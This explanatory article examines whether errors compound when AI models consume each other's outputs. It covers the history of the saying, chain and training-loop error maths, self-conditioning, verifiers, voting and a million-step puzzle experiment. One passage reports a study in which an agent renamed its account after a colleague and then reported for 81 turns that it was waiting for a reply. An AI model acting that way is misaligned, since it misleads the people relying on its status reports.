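# Garbage in, garbage out: can low-quality AI outputs be filtered or denoised before other AI systems use them?

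## The saying, and the argument built on it

"Garbage in, garbage out" (GIGO) is a saying from the early years of computing. It means that a computer given wrong data or instructions will produce wrong results, however well the machine works. People now apply it to AI systems, whose input is often the output of another AI system. For example, a language model (a program that has learned from a large body of text how to continue and answer text) may summarise a document for a second model that never receives the original, or a company may train a new model on a million answers written by an older one. Some researchers expect errors to pile up as outputs pass from one system to the next. Others reply that checks, votes and repairs along the way can remove the errors.

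### Where the saying comes from

People usually credit George Fuechsel, a programmer and instructor at IBM, with coining the saying. Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?* recounts a 2004 blog comment in which he recalled coming up with it in 1958 or 1959, while teaching IBM's customers in New York to use the 305 RAMAC computer. He had told friends and family ever since that he coined it, but in the comment he wondered whether he had.

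Nobody knows who first said "garbage in, garbage out". The Hammond Times of Indiana printed the phrase on 10 November 1957, in an article about Army mathematicians that Word Histories reproduces in *'garbage in, garbage out'* (2022). The reporter presented it as slang the mathematicians already used, so William D. Mellin, the soldier in the article, may not have invented it. Shapiro (2006), in *Antedatings in the Yale Book of Quotations*, adds a 1959 business journal that quotes an unnamed consultant.

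According to Atlas Obscura, an anonymous Wikipedia editor credited Fuechsel with the saying in August 2007, and another editor soon marked the claim as lacking a source. A printed book made the same attribution three years later, and in 2011 the Wikipedia article began citing the book in a footnote. If the book's author had relied on Wikipedia, the article was citing a source based on its own unsourced claim.

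Mellin told the reporter that a sloppily programmed problem gives an incorrect answer, and that the machine cannot correct the mistake because it cannot think for itself. By garbage he meant a faulty program. By October 1961 a newspaper in Norfolk, Virginia, was using the phrase for faulty data. Either way, the point was that a program carries out its steps on whatever it receives, without checking whether the input is true. Charles Babbage had met the opposite belief in the nineteenth century, when members of Parliament asked him whether his calculating engine would give right answers if someone put in wrong figures. He could not understand what confusion had led them to ask.

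In the 1957 article, Mellin's colleagues used the phrase for "debugging", a step in which a person compared the results with the original requirements and decided whether to run the problem again with corrections. People who repeat the phrase tend to leave out this step, in which the soldier beside the machine could fix an error that the machine could not. In December 1961, W. E. Patton complained in a letter to the Los Angeles Times that data-processing people had coined "Gigo" to excuse themselves. Patton wrote that a proper system should include controls that secure the right result.

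The saying became popular with the wider public in the 1960s. World Wide Words' *Garbage in, garbage out* suggests that it reassured people who feared for their jobs, because it implied that computers were unintelligent and needed intelligent people to run them. It also entered arguments about pooled evidence. Two psychologists, Smith and Glass, had statistically combined the results of many psychotherapy studies in a meta-analysis. Eysenck (1978), in *An Exercise in Mega-Silliness*, answered that most of the studies were badly designed and that many relied on therapists' assessments of their own patients. He argued that nobody could extract knowledge from such material, and quoted the computer specialists' axiom. Chow (1987), in *Meta-Analysis of Pragmatic and Theoretical Research*, summarises Glass's defence as the claim that many weak studies may together support a strong conclusion. Chow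 was not persuaded, partly because the pooled studies might not be independent. Much the same argument is now taking place about model outputs.

### Two ways in which one model's output feeds another

A *chain* is a sequence of model calls in which each call reads the output of earlier ones. A call is one request to a model, together with its answer. *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (2026) uses a customer-service chain. In a chain like this, a shopper asks to change the gaming mouse in an order. One model rewrites the message as a clean request, another makes a plan, a third picks the software tool to carry it out, and a fourth writes the reply. If the third model picks the wrong tool, such as one that cancels the order, the shopper may get a courteous message about the wrong action.

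Chains differ in how much earlier material each call receives. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that some designs carry every earlier answer forward, while others pass a single message from each stage to the next. In the second kind, whatever a stage leaves out of its message is unavailable to every later stage.

In a *training loop*, the outputs of one model become training data for the next. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers until its outputs resemble a set of examples. Suppose the owner of a camping shop asks a chatbot to describe a tent and puts the text on the shop's website. A year later, a developer gathers billions of web pages, including the shop's, to train a new model. Nobody intended that loop, but developers also create loops deliberately by having a strong model write or label examples. These examples are called *synthetic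 data*, meaning training data that a model produced rather than data collected from people or the world. One practitioner interviewed for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) rated AI-written text as "silver data" at best and worried about "an infinite loop of models training on their own data".

A mistake in a chain goes straight into one answer, often within seconds, and its effect ends with that task unless someone acts on it. In a training loop, one bad example among a million usually changes very little, but the new model can learn a mistake that recurs across thousands of examples and repeat it for as long as anyone uses the model. The developer does, however, have time to inspect the data before training starts.

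### The vocabulary, on 1,000 support tickets

Suppose a company receives 1,000 support tickets. One model labels each ticket "billing" or "technical" and gets 100 wrong, and a second model uses the labels. If the second model reads each label and drafts a reply, the two models form a chain. If the company trains the second model on the labelled tickets so that it can label all future ones, that is the first round of a training loop.

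The labelling model is the *generator*, the model whose outputs go on to a later stage. A *verifier* is anything that judges whether an output is good. Here it might be a support worker who reads the ticket, a program that looks up whether the customer made a recent payment, or another model. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) also uses the word for either a human or a machine. A *filter* is a rule that keeps or discards outputs according to the verifier's judgement. If the verifier rejects 80 of the 100 wrong labels and mistakenly rejects 45 of the 900 right ones, a filter that discards every rejected label leaves 875, of which 20 are wrong. The error rate falls from 10% to about 2.3%.

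Filters for training data usually combine several steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the typical ones: removing near-duplicates, discarding text with high perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text), checking the format, and keeping only examples that a judging model scores highly. A fluent, well-formatted falsehood would pass the first three steps and might well pass the judging model too.

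*Denoising* means recovering the right answer from flawed outputs by averaging, voting, repair or training, without having to discard every bad one. To repair a label, the company could send the rejected ticket back to the generator with a note on what went wrong. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on synthetic training data. Diagnosing why a sample had failed and using the diagnosis to regenerate it rescued more samples than asking the model again.

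The company could also run the generator three times on every ticket and take the majority label. This reduces *random error*, which varies from one output to the next and cancels across many outputs, but not *systematic error*, which goes in the same direction each time.

Suppose that 40 of the 100 wrong labels belong to customers whose device will not charge. The generator files every one of them under "billing", because of the word "charge", and does so on every run. The other 60 errors fall by chance among the remaining 960 tickets, which gives each of those tickets a 1 in 16 chance of a wrong label on any one run. If the runs are independent, the probability that at least two of the three are wrong is

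3 × (1/16)² × (15/16) + (1/16)³ ≈ 0.011,

or about 11 tickets in 960. Voting has cut the random errors from 60 to about 11. The 40 systematic errors are all still there, and the vote on each of them was unanimous, so the company cannot even find them by looking for close votes.

### The pessimistic argument

Applied to AI systems that feed one another, the old saying becomes an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

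1. The outputs of a model contain errors.
2. The next stage takes those outputs as given.
3. The next stage adds errors of its own.
4. Nothing in the pipeline (the whole series of stages) supplies the information needed to remove the errors.
5. Therefore quality falls at every stage.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) illustrates the second with a chain of four models that write a financial report as researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer. Each model receives only the previous model's text, with no source documents and no indication of how certain any figure is. In the paper's example, the researcher model gives a company's cost of goods as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst model computes a percentage rise from the false figure, the writer model attributes the rise to supply chain problems, and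 the reviewer model approves the report because its parts are consistent with each other.

In a training loop, the second premise holds for another reason. Training pushes a model to reproduce its examples, including the errors in them. *Agentic Large Language Models* warns that, without curation, models readily pick up the quirks and statistical oddities of the models that generated their data. People can make the same mistake as the reviewer model. The National Library of Medicine describes a 1969 congressional report whose author wanted laypeople to stop thinking that GIGO stood for "Garbage in, gospel out".

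Without the third premise, errors would pass from one stage to the next but would not multiply, and the tenth stage's output would be no worse than the first's. The financial report shows how new errors arise. The analyst model derived a false percentage from the false cost figure, and the writer model then added an explanation based on both.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. A reviewer model instructed to doubt everything might flag the $71.2 billion, but it could not replace that figure with $63.1 billion without the company's accounts. Singh and Pawar argue that late stages cannot even check the original figure, because by then it has been turned into percentages and prose. Similarly, a model that receives only the label "billing" for a support ticket cannot tell that the customer wrote about a battery. In a training loop, if a rare fact has dropped out of the text that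 models write, a new model that learns from that text alone cannot recover it. This is one route to *model collapse*, the degradation of models trained on earlier models' outputs.

### The reply, and two versions of the claim

The reply is that the second and fourth premises are false. A stage need not accept every input, because the pipeline's builders can put a filter in front of it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* notes that practitioners often filter synthetic data before training on it, whereas the earlier studies it discusses all assumed that they do not.

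The missing information can come from several places. One is the original input. When Bu and colleagues gave the later stages of a chain the original problem again, they recovered much of the lost accuracy. Another is a reference document. When Singh and Pawar compared the figures with reference values at every handoff and passed corrections to the next model, far fewer false figures reached the final report. A person, a proof checker or a program that runs the code may also supply information that the generator lacked. If the errors are random, repeated outputs from the same generator may be enough, as in the vote over the tickets.

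Both denials are necessary, because a filter with no information about what is right can only discard outputs at random or by how they look, and a reference document that no stage consults changes nothing. The reply leaves the other two premises in place, so every stage still makes mistakes. If the reply is right, quality should fall where the stages add errors faster than the checks remove them, and hold or rise where the checks remove errors faster.

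Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two claims. The strong claim is that quality declines no matter what anyone puts between the stages, and the weak claim is that quality declines when nobody checks. The reply contradicts the strong claim but is consistent with the weak one.

Published wording does not always separate the strong claim from the weak one. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) attributes "irreversible defects" to the "indiscriminate use" of model-written content in training. The word "indiscriminate" limits the finding to the weak claim, although "irreversible" sounds like the strong one. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) is more explicit about chains of models. Without clear roles and checks, errors compounded and accuracy fell below that of a single competent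 model. Structured handoffs, with a record of which model was responsible for what, reliably improved accuracy.

The two claims also need different evidence. An experiment in which models use one another's outputs unchecked can support only the weak claim, however steep the decline. To support the strong claim, a researcher would have to find decline despite competent checks, or prove that no possible check could prevent it. A single pipeline that kept its quality through any number of stages would refute the strong claim.

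## How errors build up along a chain of model calls

Suppose that a chain has n steps, that each step succeeds with probability p, and that one failure anywhere spoils the final answer. If the steps fail independently of one another, two steps in a row succeed with probability p × p, three with probability p × p × p, and the whole chain with probability

P(success) = pⁿ.

A step that works 99% of the time sounds reliable, but a hundred such steps in a row succeed only 37% of the time, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. At p = 0.999, the same hundred steps succeed 90% of the time. To find the length at which success falls to one half, set pⁿ = 0.5 and solve for n:

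n = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

This gives 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 steps at p = 0.999. When errors are rare, the number of steps is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate tenfold allows a chain about ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that single-step tests hide this gain. On such a test, going from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by less than one percentage point.

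The formula assumes that steps fail independently, that the error rate stays constant, and that mistakes are never repaired. None of these assumptions holds in practice. Some violations make the chain more reliable than the formula predicts, and others make it less reliable.

### LeCun's argument about long answers

The best-known use of the formula concerns a single answer from a single model. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that long answers are therefore almost certain to go wrong. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good, an answer of T tokens is fully correct with probability (1 − e)ᵀ. If e is 1%, half of all answers have gone wrong by about the 70th token, three or four sentences in.

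Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the argument to a paper LeCun wrote in 2022. Sinha and colleagues cite slides from a debate in March 2023, one of which has the title "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". ("Autoregressive" means that the model generates each token from the earlier ones.)

Miranda accepts the algebra but doubts that it describes the systems people run. A model that writes a mathematical proof can work with a proof checker, which rejects invalid steps so the model can go back and try others. Miranda proposes plotting success against length for such systems to see whether LeCun's curve fits better than a model in which the system can recover from errors, but reports no measurements.

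Even so, long correct answers limit how large e can be. If a model writes a 10,000-token program that works half the time, LeCun's formula implies that it makes an unrepaired error on only about one token in 14,000. Perhaps the model makes mistakes that rarely, or makes many more and repairs most of them. Both cases would give the same e, because e includes only unrepaired errors.

### When a model reads its own mistakes

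Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption that the error rate stays constant, using a simple task. They gave a model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

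The researchers ran open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. If its error rate had been constant, its accuracy would have been at most 95.5% per turn, well below what it achieved at the start.

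So accuracy fell as the conversation grew. One possible cause was length, since models often handle long inputs worse than short ones. Another was that the conversation now contained the model's own wrong totals. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that either all were correct or a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone caused some of the drop. Much larger models, with over 200 billion parameters, showed almost none of this decline. Accuracy fell further when the history contained wrong answers, and it kept falling as the share of wrong answers rose. This happened in larger models too. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect *self-conditioning*. They suggest that language models learn to continue a text in the way it has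 gone so far, so a wrong sum becomes the most likely continuation of a list of wrong sums.

Models that reason before they answer did not show the effect. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when they were all correct. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models' reinforcement learning may explain this, because it rewards a correct result more than a likely continuation. They also note that the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have led the models to work out each turn afresh.

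Deleting old turns from the history helped the other models too, but this works only when the recent turns contain everything the model needs. Telling a model to recheck its earlier total had mixed results. Rechecking lengthened the conversation, and the models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while doing it.

The researchers also measured how many numbers a reasoning model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. Both models date from 2025 and newer ones have long replaced them, but their results illustrate the formula. If the error rate per step is constant, these lengths correspond to accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.95% per step, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points made a fivefold difference in length.

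Self-conditioning makes a model that has made one mistake less likely to get the next step right. This matters when mistakes can be repaired. If a single mistake ruins the result, the model's later performance makes no difference, and only the effect of length can lower the chance of success.

It is less clear how often this happens outside arithmetic. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed runs from three tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using software tools. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores described in text). Unlike in the main experiment, the agents' histories were not controlled, so an agent that repeated the same failing search may have learned the habit from its own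 history or may have been unable to find a better approach.

### Some tasks fail every time

Errors are not independent either. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, gives each test task to a model six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, around the length at which the model succeeded half the time. If every run had been a coin toss, about one task in 32 would have had the same result on all six runs. Instead, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third.

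This means a model can complete more long tasks than its average error rate suggests. Suppose a model gets 99.9% of steps right on half of all tasks and 98% on the other half. Its average is 98.95%, so the formula predicts that it completes 0.5% of tasks with 500 steps. The true share is 30%, because the model completes 61% of the easier tasks and almost none of the harder ones. If a model fails the same task on every run, its errors are largely systematic, and running it again doesn't help.

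### Getting back on track

The assumption that nobody repairs a mistake has the largest effect on the result. Miranda's alternative has two states, on track and off track. Let a be the chance that a step takes the work off track, and r the chance that a step brings it back. After n steps the work is on track with probability

r/(a + r) + a/(a + r) × (1 − a − r)ⁿ.

With r = 0 this reduces to the original formula. With any repair at all, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first remains. The table takes a as 1%:

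| Chance of repair at each step | On track after 100 steps | On track after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 5% | 83% | 83% |
| 20% | 95% | 95% |

A model that notices and fixes only one in twenty of its outstanding errors at each step does as well after 1,000 steps as after 100, as long as the errors stay repairable. Some do not, such as a payment to the wrong supplier, which an agent cannot reverse just by reconsidering it.

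Agents also miss chances to recover from errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six systems in which several models work together. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. Returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough to prevent the failure in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent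 would have followed again.

These figures cover only failed runs. A run in which an agent noticed and fixed a mistake would probably have succeeded, and so been left out of the sample. The study therefore can't be used to estimate r. The researchers also had a language model annotate each run once, although for most runs they could compare its findings with earlier human labels. The study does show that the information needed for a repair was often already available but wasn't used.

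### How a false figure changes form

In other chains, an error may become less likely to be repaired as it moves along. In Singh and Pawar's financial chain, the false cost figure first appeared as a plain fact, then as a derived percentage, then as part of a narrative, and finally as an approved conclusion.

Singh and Pawar planted 346 false figures in the first model's answers to 140 questions, changing dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. At each handoff, a program compared the figures in the text with reference values. The program missed 24.6% of the false figures after the researcher model, 48.3% after the analyst and 89.3% after the writer.

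The last two rates make the errors look harder to catch than they were. They appear to be shares of all 346 planted figures, including those no longer in the text, often because an earlier check had led to a correction. Only about a quarter of the planted figures remained when the writer model had finished. Of the figures still present at each handoff, the program caught roughly 78% at the first, 74% at the second and 43% at the third. Errors did become harder to catch, but mostly when the writer model turned numbers into prose.

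Singh and Pawar also multiplied the three escape rates, much as the basic formula multiplies success rates, and predicted that 10.6% of the false figures would survive to the end. They measured 16.2%, and attributed the difference to rounding and number formats that the program failed to match. Like the basic formula, their calculation also assumes independence, in this case between the checks. But the first check caught 75.4% of the planted figures and all three together caught 76.9%, so a figure that got past the first check nearly always got past the others.

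In a separate test, the researchers asked GPT-4o to flag suspicious claims without giving it a source. It flagged 72.0% of the planted figures in the first model's text and 50.9% in the final report. That fits with errors becoming harder to see, although some of the missed figures may have dropped out of the report. Because the researchers planted the errors, neither test measures how often models make such mistakes on their own.

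### What each rewrite loses

The same experiment measured how well specific details survive as models rewrite a text in turn. In a version of the chain without checks, 96.8% of the planted figures were recognisable in the first text, 92.2% after the analyst model, 65.9% after the writer and 60.7% after the reviewer. The losses relative to the previous stage were therefore about 5%, 29% and 8%.

The writer model had to produce a narrative of 300 to 500 words, which probably explains why so many of the planted figures disappeared in the middle of the chain. Nothing in its input marked those figures as false, so it presumably dropped many true ones too. The final report had fewer errors than the first draft, so a reader who counted only errors might conclude that the chain had improved the text, when it had mainly shortened it.

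It is realistic to assume that lost details stay lost whenever the later models cannot see the original. A chain that kept 95% of the details at each rewrite would keep 60% after ten rounds and 8% after fifty. Projecting that far from one average rate is risky, though, because the losses in Singh and Pawar's chain were uneven. A request to compress a text removes far more detail than a request to review it.

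### Tasks that take a person days

Language models can complete longer tasks than they once could because their error rates have fallen. METR tracks this progress with the *time horizon*, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is the time that skilled people typically take to do the tasks a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In November 2026 METR published an update that added much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models could by then complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

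If each minute of human work counts as one step, a horizon of one hour corresponds to a 1.2% chance per step of an error that the model never repairs, and a horizon of a 40-hour working week corresponds to 0.03%. We can't tell from the horizon how much of this drop in the error rate comes from fewer mistakes and how much from more repairs. Repair must account for some of it, because METR's typical long task involves debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes new problems, and an agent that couldn't recover from a wrong guess would rarely finish.

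However, a minute of human work is a poor unit for measuring how errors build up. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the models hardly rose between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, then rose steadily again for longer ones. If errors occurred at a constant rate per minute, the thirty-minute tasks would have been much harder than the two-minute ones.

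The length of a horizon is also less certain than its growth. Faisal notes that the human times for METR's new tasks are mostly estimates. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons on an earlier set of tasks by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of that analysis.

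A model with a long horizon may still fail when it repeats a short task thousands of times. METR counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A model that solved 99% of such problems would have a 0.004% chance of solving all 1,000. The horizon is the task length at which half the attempts fail, but a company that runs a chain on every customer order needs a failure rate far below 50%. METR does not report a horizon for 99% success because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

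Results are also weaker on tasks that cannot be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff judged none of the designs useful, although the best models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. OpenAI found that its models did worse on real tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026) used internal data of this sort in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to calculate that time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, at 80% success, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These comparisons involve different kinds of tasks, so they cannot separate the effect of accumulated errors from that of vaguer instructions or missing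 background.

Most of METR's tasks involve software, where an agent can run its code, see it fail and try again. The reviewer model in the financial chain could not do this. It did not have the company's accounts, and a model with a longer time horizon would not have had them either.

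## Checking and voting between steps

A long chain can stay reliable even if the model that makes a mistake doesn't correct it. Its builders can add a check after a step, or run the step several times and compare the answers. Designers of early computers had a similar problem, because relays and other electrical parts sometimes fail.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, showed how to build a reliable machine out of parts that each fail now and then. These lectures appeared in print in 1956. His method was to send the same input through three identical machines and pass their outputs to a "majority organ", a part that repeats whatever at least two of the three agree on. The majority organ can fail too, and gives the opposite of its proper output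 with probability ε. If each machine is wrong with probability η, the result of the vote is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

The expression 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two of the three machines are wrong. If each machine is wrong 10% of the time and the majority organ fails 1% of the time, the vote is wrong 3.7% of the time.

When a long computation repeats this vote at every stage, the error rate settles at a fixed level instead of growing. For ε = 1% that level is just above 1%, and for ε = 8% it is about 10%. If ε is one sixth or more, the error rate drifts towards 50%.

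These are best-case figures. To make the method work for any circuit, von Neumann needed parts that fail less than 0.73% of the time. The number of parts roughly tripled with each added layer, which he called impractical. He then replaced each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same message, and read the message from the large majority of the wires. With enough wires in each bundle, he could make the chance of a wrong result as small as he liked. According to Gacs and Reif (1988), his design replaces a circuit of n perfect parts with one of about n log n unreliable parts.

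The proof assumes that every part fails with the same probability, independently of the others. Von Neumann wrote that dependent failures would be more realistic, but he kept the simpler assumption. In a chain of language models, an ordinary program can count the votes almost without error, so the limit of one sixth matters much less than the assumption of independence. Copies of one model have the same training and often the same input, so they can make the same mistakes.

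### A check that makes mistakes

A check can use information that the voters lack, but it makes mistakes too. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, describes a check with four numbers. It catches a share c of the wrong steps, and the system repairs a share r of those it catches. It also raises a false alarm on a share f of the correct steps, and the attempted repair damages a share b of those. If a step is right with probability p before the check, it is right afterwards with probability

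p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr.

The first term covers correct steps that survive the check, and the second covers wrong steps that the system repairs.

A chain of ten steps that are each right 95% of the time succeeds 60% of the time without a check. A check with c = 0.8, r = 0.7, f = 0.1 and b = 0.2 raises each step's accuracy to 95.9% and the chain's success rate to 66%. A worse check, with c = 0.5, r = 0.5, f = 0.2 and b = 0.3, lowers them to about 90.6% and 37%. The worse check catches half of all errors, but there are 19 correct steps for every wrong one, so it breaks more correct steps than it fixes wrong ones.

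A check helps only if (1 − p)cr is greater than pfb, so its value depends on the model as well as the check. The better of these two checks lowers the success rate when steps are more than 96.6% reliable. At p = 0.99, it would lower the ten-step success rate from 90% to 78%. A company that upgrades its model may therefore need to remove a check that used to help.

Dastidar measured these numbers in Leni, an AI business analyst that the author's own company sells. After Leni edits a spreadsheet, a separate program recalculates every formula, and a small model compares the results with the task. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, this check caught about 20% of the failures, and about 75% of the repairs worked. Dastidar observed no damage to correct work. The check fixed six tasks, which raised the score by 1.5 percentage points, from 89.75% to 91.25%. Leni's prompts and surrounding software had already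 added about 9.5 points over the model alone. In a preliminary test where the model that edited the spreadsheet also did the comparing, the check fixed only two tasks.

Checks can also be expensive. Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, found that checking a single output could multiply its cost by up to 53, and that some checks lowered accuracy. To learn which steps were worth checking, they planted faults in more than 100 workflows and measured the effect on the final answer. Faults in the last step did the most damage because no later step could correct them, followed by faults in the first step. Later steps often corrected faults in the middle. Checking only the steps most at risk, with a suitable check for each, raised accuracy by 18.3% on average over unchecked workflows.

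### Voting until one answer leads

*Self-consistency* is a vote among one model's repeated answers. A fixed number of votes wastes calls on easy steps and may be too small for hard ones. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) adapted the number to each step by asking until one answer had k more votes than any other.

Suppose that only two answers ever come up, the right one with probability p and a wrong one with probability 1 − p. For every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, there is a mirror image in which the wrong answer wins. If the loser has w votes, the winner has w + k, so the two sequences have probabilities pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ and (1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏpʷ. Whatever w is, the first is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times the second. The right answer therefore wins with probability

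P(right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ),

which agrees with the formula that Meyerson and colleagues use. If the steps are independent, a chain of s steps has no errors at all with probability P(right)ˢ. The table takes p as 0.99 and s as 1,048,575:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong decision at one step | Expected wrong decisions in the chain | Chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0 |
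| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

With a lead of three, the vote goes wrong about once in a million steps. The chain has slightly more than a million steps, so the expected number of errors is just above one, and the chance of having none is about 34%. A lead of four raises that chance to 99% and takes about a third more calls, with an average of about 4.1 votes per step instead of 3.1. Each further vote of lead allows a chain about 99 times as long with the same chance of a flawless run, so the number of votes per step grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length.

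Voting depends on the right answer being the most likely one. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, voting until one answer leads by three votes selects the wrong answer in 77% of cases. Requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer even more likely to win.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested their rule on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The reasoning models of 2025 began to fail beyond five or six disks when other researchers asked them for a whole solution at once.

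In the new experiment, a program called the model separately for each move. Each prompt contained a general strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The prompt left out the rest of the history, so a long list of earlier mistakes could not lead the model into more. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before it answers. For each move, the program collected answers until one led by three votes. It discarded replies that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because such replies were wrong more often.

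All 1,048,575 moves were correct. A lead of three votes was enough because GPT-4.1 mini was right well over 99% of the time. The researchers had chosen this lead (k = 3) to give at least a 95% chance of a flawless run, which by the formula requires an error rate below about 0.4% per vote.

The errors were not completely independent. In a trial, the model attempted 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice and never got the same move wrong both times. In the full experiment, however, when the researchers also counted very long replies, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than expected by chance. Discarding the suspect replies removed some of these repeated errors, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

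This result contradicts the strong claim that quality must fall no matter what anyone puts between the stages. The result covers only a million steps, but if the formula's assumptions hold, it gives no length at which the method stops working. The method removed errors using information from the model's own repeated answers.

### Tasks that do not divide into moves

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The researchers knew every step in advance, and a short list of disks and pegs contains everything the next call needs. Each move has one right answer, so a program can count votes by exact match. Two good paragraphs of a financial report would almost never match word for word, so someone would have to judge whether they meant the same thing. The moves are also about equally easy. If a task had a thousand easy steps and one the model usually gets wrong, voting would prevent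 errors on the easy steps but select the wrong answer on the hard one.

The calls also received the strategy in their instructions. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan (execution) from finding one (insight), and their main experiment tested only execution. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, using a version in which models also vote on how to divide the task.

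Voting costs more when each call makes many moves, because two calls seldom agree on all of them and an answer takes longer to build up a lead. By the researchers' cost formula, at p = 0.99, making 100 moves per call costs two to three times as much as making one, and making 1,000 costs more than 10,000 times as much.

Some tasks have parts that depend on one another, like the lines of a proof. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, argue that voting suits a question with a single answer and independent errors, while connected parts need checks that each cover a few of them. In their example, a team of models checks a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, and one step contains an arithmetic slip. If a check on a group of steps passes, every step in the group is right. If it fails, the team can blame a particular step only when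 it already knows that the others in the group are right. The theory uses the mathematics of error-correcting codes to predict how many steps stay undecided when some checks give no answer. It assumes that a check never gives a wrong answer, so it does not cover models that are confidently mistaken.

### When the voters share a mistake

If several models each answer 10% of questions wrongly and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three is wrong on 2.8% of questions, and a vote of nine on 0.09%. But if half of each model's errors fall on questions that mislead every model in the same way, a vote of three is wrong on 5.8% and a vote of nine on 5.0%. Adding more voters can't reduce the error rate below 5%, because every model gets those shared questions wrong.

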